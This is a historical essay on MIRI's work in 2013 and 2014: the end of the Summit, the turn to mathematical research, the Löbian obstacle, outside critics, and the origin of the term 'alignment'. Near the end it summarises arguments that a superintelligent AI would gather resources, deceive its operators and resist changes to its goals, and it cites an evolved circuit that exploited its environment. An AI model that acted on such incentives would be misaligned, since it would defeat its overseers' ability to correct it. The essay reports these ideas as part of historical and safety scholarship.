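According to Timelines, SU did not continue the Summit in its old form. There is also no sign of the promised co-production. MIRI's website described the Summit as an annual conference that MIRI produced with SU, but the recordings listed there stop at 2012, the last year the Institute ran the event alone. MIRI did not replace the Summit, and wrote in 2014 that it had no plans to sell tickets to a new conference.

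Timelines describes EA Global as a partial successor to the Summit. EA Global is a conference for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Amy Willey Labenz, who ran the Institute's last three Summits and left around the time of the sale, organised EA Global in some years.

The sale also ended the Institute's brief use of singularity.org. The Institute had bought the address from a previous owner, and had made it the main address of its website only six months before selling it. Timelines traced its history from archived copies of the site:

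| Date | What visitors to singularity.org found |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2011 | A placeholder page from a company that sells web addresses |
| July to October 2011 | The Institute's answers to common questions about the singularity |
| February to May 2012 | The Institute's website, by way of its older address |
| From the second half of June 2012 | The Institute's website |
| March to July 2013 | MIRI's new website, by way of a redirect |
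| By 4 August 2013 | A site run by SU |

MIRI had promised to open its site at intelligence.org before 5 March, and announced it on 28 February. The staff's old email addresses had stopped working by the time of MIRI's *March Newsletter*. MIRI seems to have added the new name to older pages. Its newsletter dated 9 January already uses the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, three weeks before MIRI announced it. The fundraising appeal of 6 December also uses the new name, although "SI" remains in one sentence.

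The word "singularity" soon disappeared from other titles. Muehlhauser's talk at the Summit in October 2012 was called "The Singularity, Promise and Peril", and his talk at Stanford on 6 February 2013 was called "Superhuman Artificial Intelligence: Promise and Peril". His online book, *Facing the Singularity*, became *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* when MIRI published it on 1 February.

In the summary of the Stanford talk, Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, called for investment in "AI safety research", so that it would outpace research that made AI more capable. A week before the talk, the institute had chosen a name that avoided the phrase "AI safety". The fund from the sale was still for "Friendly AI" researchers.

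## What changed in the Institute's work in 2013 and 2014

MIRI spent the two years after its renaming trying to shift from outreach to research. In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that outreach had taken up most of the organisation's effort from 2006 until early 2013. He saw the task as turning MIRI into a research institute and creating a new field for it to work in.

### Less outreach, more mathematics

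In April 2013 MIRI (2013) published its strategy for the year, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. MIRI had given up rationality training and the Summit, and now did only research. It planned to put less effort into public outreach and give priority to "Friendly AI math research".

MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much. Two university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were also doing outreach, and MIRI could not match their prestige.

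MIRI chose to focus on mathematics over the other research it had done. Its expository research explained existing ideas, and its strategic research examined how AI would develop and what people could usefully do about it now. MIRI expected little from more exposition, partly because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was finishing a book on superintelligence. It still valued strategic research, but few people could do it well, and academics who did not share MIRI's assumptions tended to ignore it. A mathematician, however, could quickly understand a precisely stated problem and enjoy working on it without worrying about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

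MIRI applied the same reasoning within Friendly AI. It separated "math problems" from "philosophy problems", which were so confusing that nobody yet knew how to state them. Its example of a philosophy problem was how to extrapolate human values, the subject of Yudkowsky's CEV proposal. MIRI hoped that people would eventually turn such questions into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done for information, but gave them low priority for 2013. The part of Friendly AI that outsiders knew best was therefore a minor concern for MIRI more than a year and a half before it gave up the term.

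These arguments were mostly about what MIRI could do well and whom it could attract. They did not show that the mathematical problems mattered most to AI safety, and outsiders soon pressed MIRI on that point.

### Whether the mission stayed the same

In the same post MIRI wrote that its mission "remains the same", but it put a new statement of purpose in its 2013 tax return and kept it for 2014 and 2015. According to Civic Intelligence's copy of the 2014 return, the purpose was "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". MIRI listed four means: research, raising awareness, advising researchers, leaders and the public, and, "as necessary", building such an intelligence itself "with humane, stable goals".

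The earlier statements had mostly concerned an AI, or a theory of one, that the Institute would help produce, while the new one covered AI produced by anyone. It also restored the founders' ambition of building an AI, which the Institute had dropped from its wording in 2010, but only as a last resort.

The new statement paraphrased "Singularity" and "Friendly" without using either word. "The creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" is very nearly Yudkowsky's 2000 definition of the Singularity. "Humane, stable goals" matches the April post, in which MIRI described a Friendly AI as a stably self-improving AI with humane values.

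MIRI's claim is fair if "mission" means the outcome it wanted, which had changed little since 2001. But the statement is a poor guide to how MIRI spent its time. MIRI added raising awareness to its formal purposes in the same year it cut back outreach, and it dropped the aim of fostering a research community just as it began trying to create one.

### Money and staff

ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*, which republishes US tax returns, gives these totals:

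| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $946,356 | $1,633,946 | $1,722,383 | $1,127,845 |
| Gifts | $664,211 | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 | $1,237,556 |
| Income from its own activities | $282,134 | $295,086 | $1,203 | $6,794 |
| Total spending | $955,744 | $1,314,099 | $702,093 | $947,787 |
| Salaries | $320,630 | $428,321 | $301,389 | $438,337 |

The third row shows the loss of the Summit. Spending fell by 47% in 2013, and lower salary costs account for only about a fifth of the drop. Most of the rest probably came from no longer paying for the Summit and rationality training. MIRI ended 2013 with net assets of $1,778,189, two and a half times what it had spent that year. It was putting a larger share of its effort into research, but its whole operation was much smaller.

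For 2012, ProPublica lists $332,324 from the sale of assets, probably from selling the Summit, since it lists nothing in that category for 2010 or 2011. A payment of about a million dollars for the Summit in 2012 is therefore unlikely. ProPublica lists another $365,806 from asset sales in 2013, but some or all of that may have come from the donated XRP.

The shift from outreach to research is harder to trace in MIRI's spending, because MIRI reported a single figure for both programmes in its 2014 return. That figure was $418,511, or 44% of its total spending. Management and administration cost $480,755, including $107,971 in legal fees.

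Most of the people who had run the old activities left. Vassar had resigned as president in late 2011 but stayed on the board. Anna Salamon, a research fellow, became executive director of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over rationality training. MIRI told its supporters that by January 2013 CFAR was a separate charity supported by its own funds. The two organisations remained close. They had offices at the same address in Berkeley, and MIRI gave CFAR $20,000 in 2014.

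Timelines records two departures, besides Willey Labenz's, that MIRI attributed to its change of direction. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January 2013, and Ioven Fables, an executive assistant, left in April.

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. The other four were Muehlhauser, his deputy Louie Helm, and two programme managers. Muehlhauser defended the ratio because he thought good administrators were easier to find than good Friendly AI researchers, and he wanted researchers to spend almost no time on the grant proposals, events and bibliographies that university staff often have to handle.

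In March 2014, MIRI announced four new researchers. Two of them, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, were to work on Friendly AI. Both had attended workshops that MIRI used to find recruits. Soares, then at Google, had prepared by studying textbooks from a reading list on MIRI's website.

### Workshops and interviews

MIRI tried workshops before hiring because they were a cheap way to find out which people and problems were promising. It expected most to cost about $5,000 each. It modeled them on a four-person meeting in November 2012, which had gone better than the Institute expected.

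| Dates | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | 4 | Probability and self-reference in logic |
| 3–24 April 2013 | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | As many open problems as possible |
| 8–14 July 2013 | 8 | Reasoning with limited computing power; agents that reason about themselves |
| 7–13 September 2013 | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013, at Oxford | 11 | As in July |
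| 14–20 December 2013 | 13 | As in July |

Thirty-five researchers attended MIRI's five workshops in 2013. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, and three were assistant professors or higher. From June to the end of the year, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend and judged 60 of the applicants promising. About half of the 23 applicants who attended that year had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

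Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years together. For 2000 to 2012 he counted only a few non-technical works such as *Creating Friendly AI*, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. For 2013 he counted five papers and seven technical reports. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013, most of it unpublished, which outsiders could not check.

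He was less satisfied with the effect on other researchers. The workshops had prompted less independent work than he had hoped, and almost all the participants were under 30 and had few publications. Leading researchers often told him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that following it would take more effort than they were willing to make. This weakened the argument that mathematics would win attention in universities, at least in the first year.

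MIRI kept up some strategic work, chiefly a series of interviews with experts on a wide range of topics. It published 19 interviews in 2013 and 56 in 2014 by Timelines' count, though MIRI counted 54 for 2014. It had begun nearly all of them by early 2014 and made them a low priority in the middle of that year because each new one was adding less. MIRI held only one research workshop in 2014. It hosted eight visiting researchers and started MIRIx, a programme of more than ten local groups that studied MIRI's research.

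### The Löbian obstacle

The workshops spent the most time on the problem of how an AI could trust a new version of itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a mathematician who had worked with the Institute since 2007, described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Yudkowsky brought a draft to the April workshop, rewrote it based on the participants' findings, and published it in June. MIRI later called this line of research "Vingean reflection".

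A self-improving AI should approve a successor only if the successor will pursue the same goal, and the successor should apply the same standard to its own successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. To make the question precise, they imagined an agent with a goal, G, and a formal system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference such as those of ordinary arithmetic. The agent takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G.

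The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □φ for the statement "there is a proof of φ in T". For any system T that includes basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem is:

**If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.**

The formula in brackets means "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts T would accept this for every φ, but Löb showed that T can prove it only when it can already prove φ. If T could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it could also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

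Now suppose the agent considers building a successor that has the same goal, the same rule and the same system T. It needs a proof that building the successor leads to G. It cannot predict the successor's actions one by one, especially if the successor is cleverer, so it has to reason from the successor's rule:

1. The successor will take an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G.
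2. So if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).
3. So b really does lead to G.
4. The successor takes b, so G comes about.

The agent can prove the first two steps by reading the successor's code. The third step requires T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only for actions it can already prove lead to G. The agent would have to check all the possible actions itself, which would leave little need for a successor. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that relies on proofs in T, even though it relies on them itself whenever it acts.

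An agent can get past the third step if its own system is stronger than its successor's. For example, the agent can use T together with every statement of the form □φ → φ, while the successor uses plain T. The agent can then vouch for the successor's proofs, but the successor cannot vouch for another agent that uses T, so it has to build something weaker. If the designers start with ten extra layers of trust, the agents use them up in ten generations. An AI meant to improve itself many times would lose some of its reasoning power with each rewrite.

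Researchers had several partial remedies by the end of 2013:

- **The infinite waterfall.** This is an endless descending series of formal systems, each able to prove that the next is sound. The agents never run out of layers, but each successor still reasons in a weaker system than its maker. The method came out of Yudkowsky's unpublished work between 2003 and 2009.
- **Parametric polymorphism.** Fallenstein's approach lets every generation use the same system, which mentions an unspecified whole number, κ. As long as κ is above zero, the system can trust anything it proves, provided it replaces κ with κ − 1 in the conclusion. An agent shows that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, and then needs its successor to be safe for only κ − 1. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the statement the agent trusts differs slightly from the one proved. The price is that the goal must be something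 an agent can check over a limited number of steps.
- **Probabilistic logic.** Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, since it could then express "this sentence is false". At the November 2012 workshop Paul Christiano, Mihály Bárász, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a loophole. A system can assign probabilities to its own sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, if it knows them to any desired precision but never exactly. MIRI thought this might lead to a solution of the tiling problem but did not claim to have one.

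Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only a crude way of extending their results to agents that weigh probabilities and expected benefits, as any agent in the real world must. The mathematics behind the obstacle is sound, but how much the obstacle matters for AI safety depends on whether advanced AI will use anything like proof to decide how to rewrite itself.

### What outsiders made of the research

Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the Institute's core staff gave too little time to Friendly AI theory. The new strategy resolved that complaint, but it did not persuade him that the theory was worth the time. On 27 October 2013 he, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, published a transcript of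 the meeting as *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Karnofsky began by admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often agreed that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he did not really know what it was.

He wanted to know whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI or to produce research for others to use. Yudkowsky thought that nobody else was dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". He didn't think the eventual project had to be MIRI's own, but he thought its designers would have to put safety first from the beginning. He doubted that MIRI could hand a set of results to a careless project thirty years later and make its AI safe.

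Muehlhauser gave different reasons for the turn to research. He expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to solve the technical problems. He also thought technical problems attracted cleverer people, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too.

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and did not accept that AI researchers generally regarded self-reference as an important problem. He also questioned the need to design systems for safety from the start. He argued that doing so required less technical work but much more effort to persuade the designers, and that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it.

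Amodei gave the example of a vision system that Google might build in ten or twenty years by statistical learning, without anyone understanding how it worked internally. He doubted that an AI containing such a part would necessarily be dangerous, and asked at what level of a system the designers had to start thinking about its goals.

Yudkowsky answered that the level depended on what the part did. He would be happy to put a well-understood learning algorithm for vision into a Friendly AI, because it would supply information and make no decisions. He was far more worried about parts that chose actions, especially those that changed the AI's own code, where one mistake could permanently alter its purpose. A designer who began with a safe overall structure could use many kinds of component inside it. He was much more pessimistic about adding that structure to a large system that already worked.

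Steinhardt suspected that MIRI did not trust statistical evidence at all. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted statistical guarantees, but only within the conditions they covered. If a thousand independent draws from the same barrel produced no failures, he would trust the next draw. He said a superintelligent AI would not be another draw from that barrel, because it could do things it had never done during testing.

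Muehlhauser compared the work to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that Mars was a simple environment, and that most of what the engineers knew would not carry over to complicated ones. Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence would need far more work. MIRI did not propose to rely on proof alone, so the two sides were closer on methods than they first appeared. But nearly all of MIRI's published research at the time dealt with logic and decision theory, so its critics could reasonably ask who would do the other kinds of work.

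MIRI (2014) reported the meeting on its blog in January 2014. Karnofsky met MIRI again on 16 January to discuss strategy for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and Steinhardt followed on 21 January. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that such conversations helped persuade Karnofsky's colleagues to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it one of their main causes. MIRI interested them more in the problem than in its own research.

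In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. Its advisers, including Steinhardt, Amodei and Christiano, reviewed five of MIRI's results from 2015 and 2016. They thought the research was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI through deep learning within twenty years. Christiano, who had worked on these problems with MIRI since the first workshop, tended to be the most optimistic.

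### "Friendly AI" after the renaming

MIRI continued to call its research "Friendly AI" after changing its own name. Its April 2013 strategy used the term both for its goal and for the mathematics it planned to do. Muehlhauser and Bostrom released "Why We Need Friendly AI" later that year, and the paper appeared in the journal *Think* in early 2014, according to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014). MIRI advertised its research questions as "open problems in Friendly AI", and in March 2014 it introduced two of its recruits as "Friendly AI researchers". In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), dated 11 June, Muehlhauser still proposed to invest more in a "Friendly AI (FAI) technical research agenda".

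The term "Friendly AI" was attracting little public interest. The Institute had launched Friendly-AI.com, an introductory website, in December 2011. By MIRI's figures, the site had about 50 visitors a month in 2013, compared with 2,336 for Muehlhauser's online book at IntelligenceExplosion.com and 28,613 for MIRI's main site.

Muehlhauser also had trouble defining Friendly AI research. In his review of 2013, he admitted that people could debate what counted, and for most of the review he used the term to mean whatever Yudkowsky thought it meant. This was workable while Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher, but less helpful to a mathematician elsewhere who wanted to know whether a result would count.

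In the same review, Muehlhauser argued that much of the research did not need the "Friendly AI" label. Researchers could present the Löbian obstacle as a problem in logic, and many of the other problems as ordinary questions in computer science, economics or philosophy. For every open problem Yudkowsky had described, he had found earlier related work by people outside MIRI. One example was Jürgen Schmidhuber's work from 2003 onwards on programs that rewrite themselves.

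But he did not want researchers to forget the purpose of the work. He told Steinhardt that people who treated the problems as material for a mathematics journal could work all day on something very close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing of value to it. MIRI needed a way to describe its subject that kept the purpose in view and that academics would be willing to use.

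## How "aligned" replaced "Friendly" in 2014

MIRI changed its term for its subject in the autumn of 2014, while Soares and Fallenstein were drafting a technical research agenda. In 2020 Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, checked the drafts to date the change. They still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The first public version, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", dates from 23 December, according to MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of papers that it edited after release.

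MIRI had used the word "aligned" before that autumn. Bensinger noted that the organisation had used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and its earlier papers had occasionally described an AI as aligned with human values, as one wording among several. Over those four weeks, this ordinary description became the name of the subject. Bensinger's account is the only evidence outsiders have for the dates, because the public versions begin in December.

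The old name remained in informal use. In the LessWrong thread about the agenda, *MIRI's technical research agenda*, someone still wrote of "FAI research". This person thanked readers for their proofreading, and so had probably helped write the agenda.

### The search for another name

MIRI had been dissatisfied with "Friendly AI" for some time. In 2014 a member of its staff went through the possible replacements on LessWrong and liked none of them very much. The writer thought that "Friendly AI" sounded whimsical for a serious research programme and might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the fussy robot in *Star Wars*. Most of the alternatives used "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence:

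| Name | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI, or AGI safety | Easy to understand, and governments like to pay for safety | AI researchers might reply that nobody could make such a system safe |
| High-assurance AGI | Recalled autopilots and Mars rovers, which engineers build to unusually strict standards | Nobody would believe in that much assurance for so powerful a machine |
| AGI control, or superintelligence control | Containing an AI sounds more feasible than making an unconstrained one safe | Some people would hear a plan to enslave conscious machines |
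| Ethical AGI | None offered | Sounded like philosophy, and implied that most of the work lay in choosing the AI's goals |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical" | Sounded like cranks writing about "nice" machines without any mathematics |

The writer settled on "AGI safety" as the least bad term from a list that did not include "aligned". One reader complained that "control" implied restraining an otherwise hostile process, an objection MIRI later made itself.

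MIRI faced the same difficulty when it planned an online forum for researchers while the agenda was still unfinished. In *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, it told LessWrong readers that the forum would cover "technical problems in Friendly AI", but that it wanted to keep words like "friendly" and "normative" out of the name. Such words could reinforce the impression that MIRI thought of AI as if it were human, hated AI, or was staffed by moral philosophers. The seven candidate names included Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and Reflective Agents Research Forum.

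As in 2013, MIRI cared most about how a name would sound to mathematicians and computer scientists. It asked whether a graduate student would mind putting the forum on a CV. A postdoctoral researcher in differential geometry answered that the word "engineering" alone would drive them away.

A reader asked what was wrong with moral philosophy. The post's author replied that it was a good field, but that newcomers tended to think it more central to MIRI's work than it was. Yudkowsky, for instance, thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was keeping a machine's goals stable while it rewrote itself. The reader pointed out that anyone building a general AI would face that problem, whatever its goals, and asked whether MIRI could define friendliness without relying on moral philosophy.

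This was a fair challenge, and a new name could not resolve it, because someone still has to decide what a safe machine should aim at. But the name could affect what newcomers asked about. The word "friendly" was likely to prompt questions about ethics first, and MIRI had made ethics a low priority in 2013.

### Bostrom's "control problem"

By then Nick Bostrom had given the subject a rival name, "the control problem", in his book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014. He meant the problem of how people could control what a superintelligent machine would do. He included ways of limiting a machine's abilities, such as confining it to a sealed computer, as well as ways of shaping its goals.

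One of Bostrom's approaches to goals was "indirect normativity". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, which cites the book, explains it as specifying a way to find out what we value instead of specifying the values directly. Yudkowsky's CEV is one such proposal. Many outsiders took CEV for the whole of Friendly AI, but it was only one approach to one part of Bostrom's problem.

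Bostrom's subject was nearly the same as MIRI's. Yudkowsky had defined Friendly AI in 2001 by how a system behaved, however its designers achieved that behaviour, so containment had always counted as one way to achieve it. MIRI objected to the term "control problem". On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Yudkowsky wrote that it could sound adversarial, as though a rocket were already heading the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. The article is dated 2015, but the earliest version that anyone produced in later arguments about it is from January 2017.

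Paul Christiano's experience supports this reading. In a comment under *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, he recalled that he wrote about "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "AI alignment" at the suggestion of Bensinger and MIRI, who were proposing "alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's term. MIRI probably would not have proposed a synonym for a concept it objected to.

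### Russell's essay

The other important outsider was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Its 2009 third edition had already explained the intelligence explosion, cited Yudkowsky and mentioned Friendly AI. Russell had also dealt with MIRI in person.

In November 2014 he joined a debate on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) began the debate by attacking the warnings that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had been giving about AI. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, regarded the fear of a machine takeover as an old religious story retold in technical terms. He imagined cheap drones that hunted and killed people. They would be just as deadly whether terrorists, an AI or chance directed them, so he thought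 society should worry about the drones themselves. He also complained that people used the same words for the technical work and for the mythology around it.

Edge published Lanier's piece on 14 November. Its editor, John Brockman, mentioned Bostrom's book in his introduction and invited replies of up to 500 words. MIRI (2014) had responded on its own blog by the 18th, and Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", appeared later that month.

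Russell began with the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled going home after his uranium fission experiment of March 1939 convinced that the world "was headed for grief". Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, a day after Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Russell thought a convincing argument for a small but real possibility of danger from AI was enough to justify concern, though he did not take Szilard's story as proof of that danger. He also thought many of the other contributors were answering the weaker arguments.

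In his view the danger came from machines that made very good decisions, and had nothing to do with consciousness or evil intent. A machine chooses whatever action scores best on an objective that its designers have given it. Russell saw two difficulties, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, quoted two years later as the starting point for a second MIRI agenda:

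- The objective "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", which are very hard to pin down.
- Any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and gather resources, because both help it to do its job.

Russell gave a mathematical reason for taking the first difficulty seriously. Suppose that a system controls *n* quantities and its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the other quantities to extreme values if doing so improves its score even slightly. A machine that ran a farm solely to maximize the harvest, for example, might drain the nearest river. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

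Russell proposed changing the goal of AI research from building pure intelligence to building intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this the "value alignment problem", and thought that even fairly unintelligent machines would need a solution if they worked among people. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk highlighted his comparison with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as part of the job, in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*. Yudkowsky made a similar argument against the name "AI safety" in his Arbital article, writing that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge.

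Russell and MIRI differed, however, on moral philosophy. In another piece for Edge, Russell wrote that building machines aligned with human values would turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector". He made the same prediction in slides headed "Value alignment". MIRI was choosing its vocabulary partly to avoid looking like a group of moral philosophers.

In an enthusiastic discussion of the essay on LessWrong, one reader suggested that MIRI could win support from industry by calling its subject the "AI value alignment problem" or "AI goal alignment problem". The reader argued that a company with a share-trading program that rewrote itself would pay for proof that the program's goal was still to make the company money, but would be less interested in an institute concerned with friendliness. The reader evidently did not know that MIRI was changing its drafts in the same way.

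Another reader doubted that any machine could be provably aligned with human values, since people's values conflict. Someone replied that a machine could still serve a combination of everyone's values reasonably well, which was roughly the aim of CEV. The objection applied equally to the term "Friendly".

### Who proposed the word

Russell's essay may have appeared too late to influence MIRI's drafts. The drafts had changed by 20 November, only six days after Edge published Lanier's piece, and a LessWrong reader remarked that Russell's reply came much later than the others. If MIRI got the word from Russell, it was probably in conversation.

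In a 2020 note, Bensinger recalled that Russell had suggested the term "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anybody used it publicly. In a later account, written after a brief talk with Yudkowsky, he added that MIRI and Russell had both wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem" because the field was becoming established, and that both disliked "the control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem", MIRI liked it, and both began to use it.

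Bensinger showed this account to Soares, who had co-written the agenda. Soares skimmed it and replied that it did not quite match his recollections but might be better than nothing. The account also covered MIRI's thinking in later years, so his doubts may not have been about Russell. But Soares was one of the two people best placed to know why the drafts changed, and he did not give his own version.

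A commenter who had co-hosted an event with Russell reported asking him who coined the name, and said Russell denied having done so. The commenter did not know who had, but thought the idea went back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1960s.

The denial does not necessarily contradict Bensinger, who said that Russell had suggested the word, not that he had coined it. Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in a paper for a major AI conference in 2002, twelve years before Russell's essay. Few people cited the paper, and nobody has shown that Russell read it. However, Yudkowsky credited Russell with coining "value alignment problem" in the Arbital article. Christiano also thought the word had come from Russell, though he was not sure.

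One LessWrong reader gave a different account, in which the term passed from Russell's essay to Bensinger and then to Yudkowsky, who adopted it in 2015. This does not fit the dates, because "Aligning" was in the title of MIRI's agenda in December 2014 and "aligned AI" was in the drafts a month earlier. Another reader remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good name for the field before anyone called it alignment. The replies might show who suggested what, but nobody in the discussion linked to the post.

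The surviving documents show only when each side used the word in public, and include no record of the conversation between Russell and MIRI. The explanation that fits most of the evidence is that "aligned" was already a natural way to describe the goal, at MIRI and elsewhere, and that Russell encouraged MIRI to adopt it as the name. This would account for the earlier phrases in MIRI's writing and for Russell's denial.

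Bensinger's claim that Russell disliked the term "the control problem" in 2014 is harder to accept, because Russell put "the Problem of Control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book. If the claim is true, he later changed his mind.

### The reasons MIRI gave, and when it gave them

Bensinger's main explanation for dropping "Friendly" was that it made the subject sound too narrow. MIRI had always meant Friendly AI research to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe, but the name suggested that the only task was to give a machine good values. MIRI therefore wanted a neutral word with little meaning of its own. It had preferred a general name for the organisation in 2013 for similar reasons.

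Bensinger wrote that MIRI avoided the term "value alignment" because it did not want people to mistake value learning, the problem of building a system that learns what people value, for the whole of alignment. He also objected that the phrase could suggest that people and machines both had values and needed to compromise, although in everyday speech values belong to people, and that it clashed with Yudkowsky's use of "values" for humanity's true preferences. Words like "goals" and "preferences" seemed more neutral.

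The agenda's wording is consistent with this explanation. Soares and Fallenstein put "Human Interests" in their title, not "Human Values", and MIRI listed "The value learning problem" as only one of six supporting papers. But the agenda defined an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which a newcomer could easily take to mean a machine with good values, so the definition did little to prevent that misunderstanding, if that was MIRI's aim.

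MIRI gave none of these reasons when it published the agenda. Its 2014 announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, defined "aligned" in one sentence and did not mention "Friendly AI". MIRI may have seen no need to explain the change, since most of the academics it hoped to attract had never used the old term, and an explanation would have drawn their attention to it.

MIRI had already published some of its objections to "Friendly" in the forum announcement and the staff member's list of names. Both came out before the agenda, so Bensinger did not invent the desire for a more neutral word years afterwards. In 2014, however, MIRI worried mainly that mathematicians might think it whimsical, hostile to technology or too philosophical. The argument that a name could make the problem itself seem too narrow appeared only in the list's objection to "ethical AGI", not in its objections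 to "Friendly".

The argument against "control" also changed. In 2014 the staff member feared that the word would make people think of slavery, while Yudkowsky later objected that it implied a fight with the machine. The argument against "value alignment" seems to have stayed private until Bensinger's note in 2020. By then, other researchers had been using "alignment" in their own senses for several years.

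## What the December 2014 research agenda says

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) turned "aligned" from an ordinary description into a technical term. It has only about eleven pages of argument, but it is the best record of what MIRI thought its subject consisted of when the institute dropped the name Friendly AI.

### The argument for the research

Soares and Fallenstein start from the claim that people shape the world through intelligence rather than strength or speed. They expect that, barring a catastrophe, progress in AI will eventually lead to what Bostrom called superintelligence, a system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Such a system could develop tools and strategies that gave it extraordinary power.

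The agenda says there is no reason to expect a superintelligent system to want power for its own sake, as some people do. But it argues, as Russell did, that a capable machine can be expected to gather resources whatever its goal, and humanity is using many of the resources the machine could take. There is also no reason to expect a machine to have the sense of fairness that might make it share. A superintelligent system with an arbitrary goal would therefore tend to come into conflict with people. It would have an incentive to deceive its operators and to stop them changing its goal, because it would achieve less of that goal if they succeeded.

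To avoid this, they argue, designers must meet three challenges:

1. They must create an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals they give it.
2. They must specify beneficial goals formally.
3. They must make sure that the agent helps them to improve its design, because the first version will certainly contain mistakes.

Only the second challenge is about which goals an AI should have. Even designers with entirely selfish aims would have to meet the first and third.

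Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing would be enough. Their example was a program that researchers used to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant. A superintelligent system could find far stranger solutions outside the laboratory.

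Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know exactly what problem an AI should solve before anybody built one. They took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by working back through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar description of an ideal solution for general intelligence.

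The analogy with Shannon's work on chess is incomplete because chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and Shannon did not have to discover either. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them. They argued that theory should come first when mistakes could kill people, which is a reason to want a theory but not evidence that one can be found.

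### What "aligned" meant

Soares and Fallenstein call a "smarter-than-human system" "aligned with human interests", or "aligned" for short, if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

The 2014 definition covers only a "smarter-than-human system", so it is narrower than Friendly AI was in 2001. Yudkowsky had applied the older term to any AI that could make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to anything more advanced. An AI that planned about as well as an office manager could be Friendly, but it falls outside the 2014 definition.

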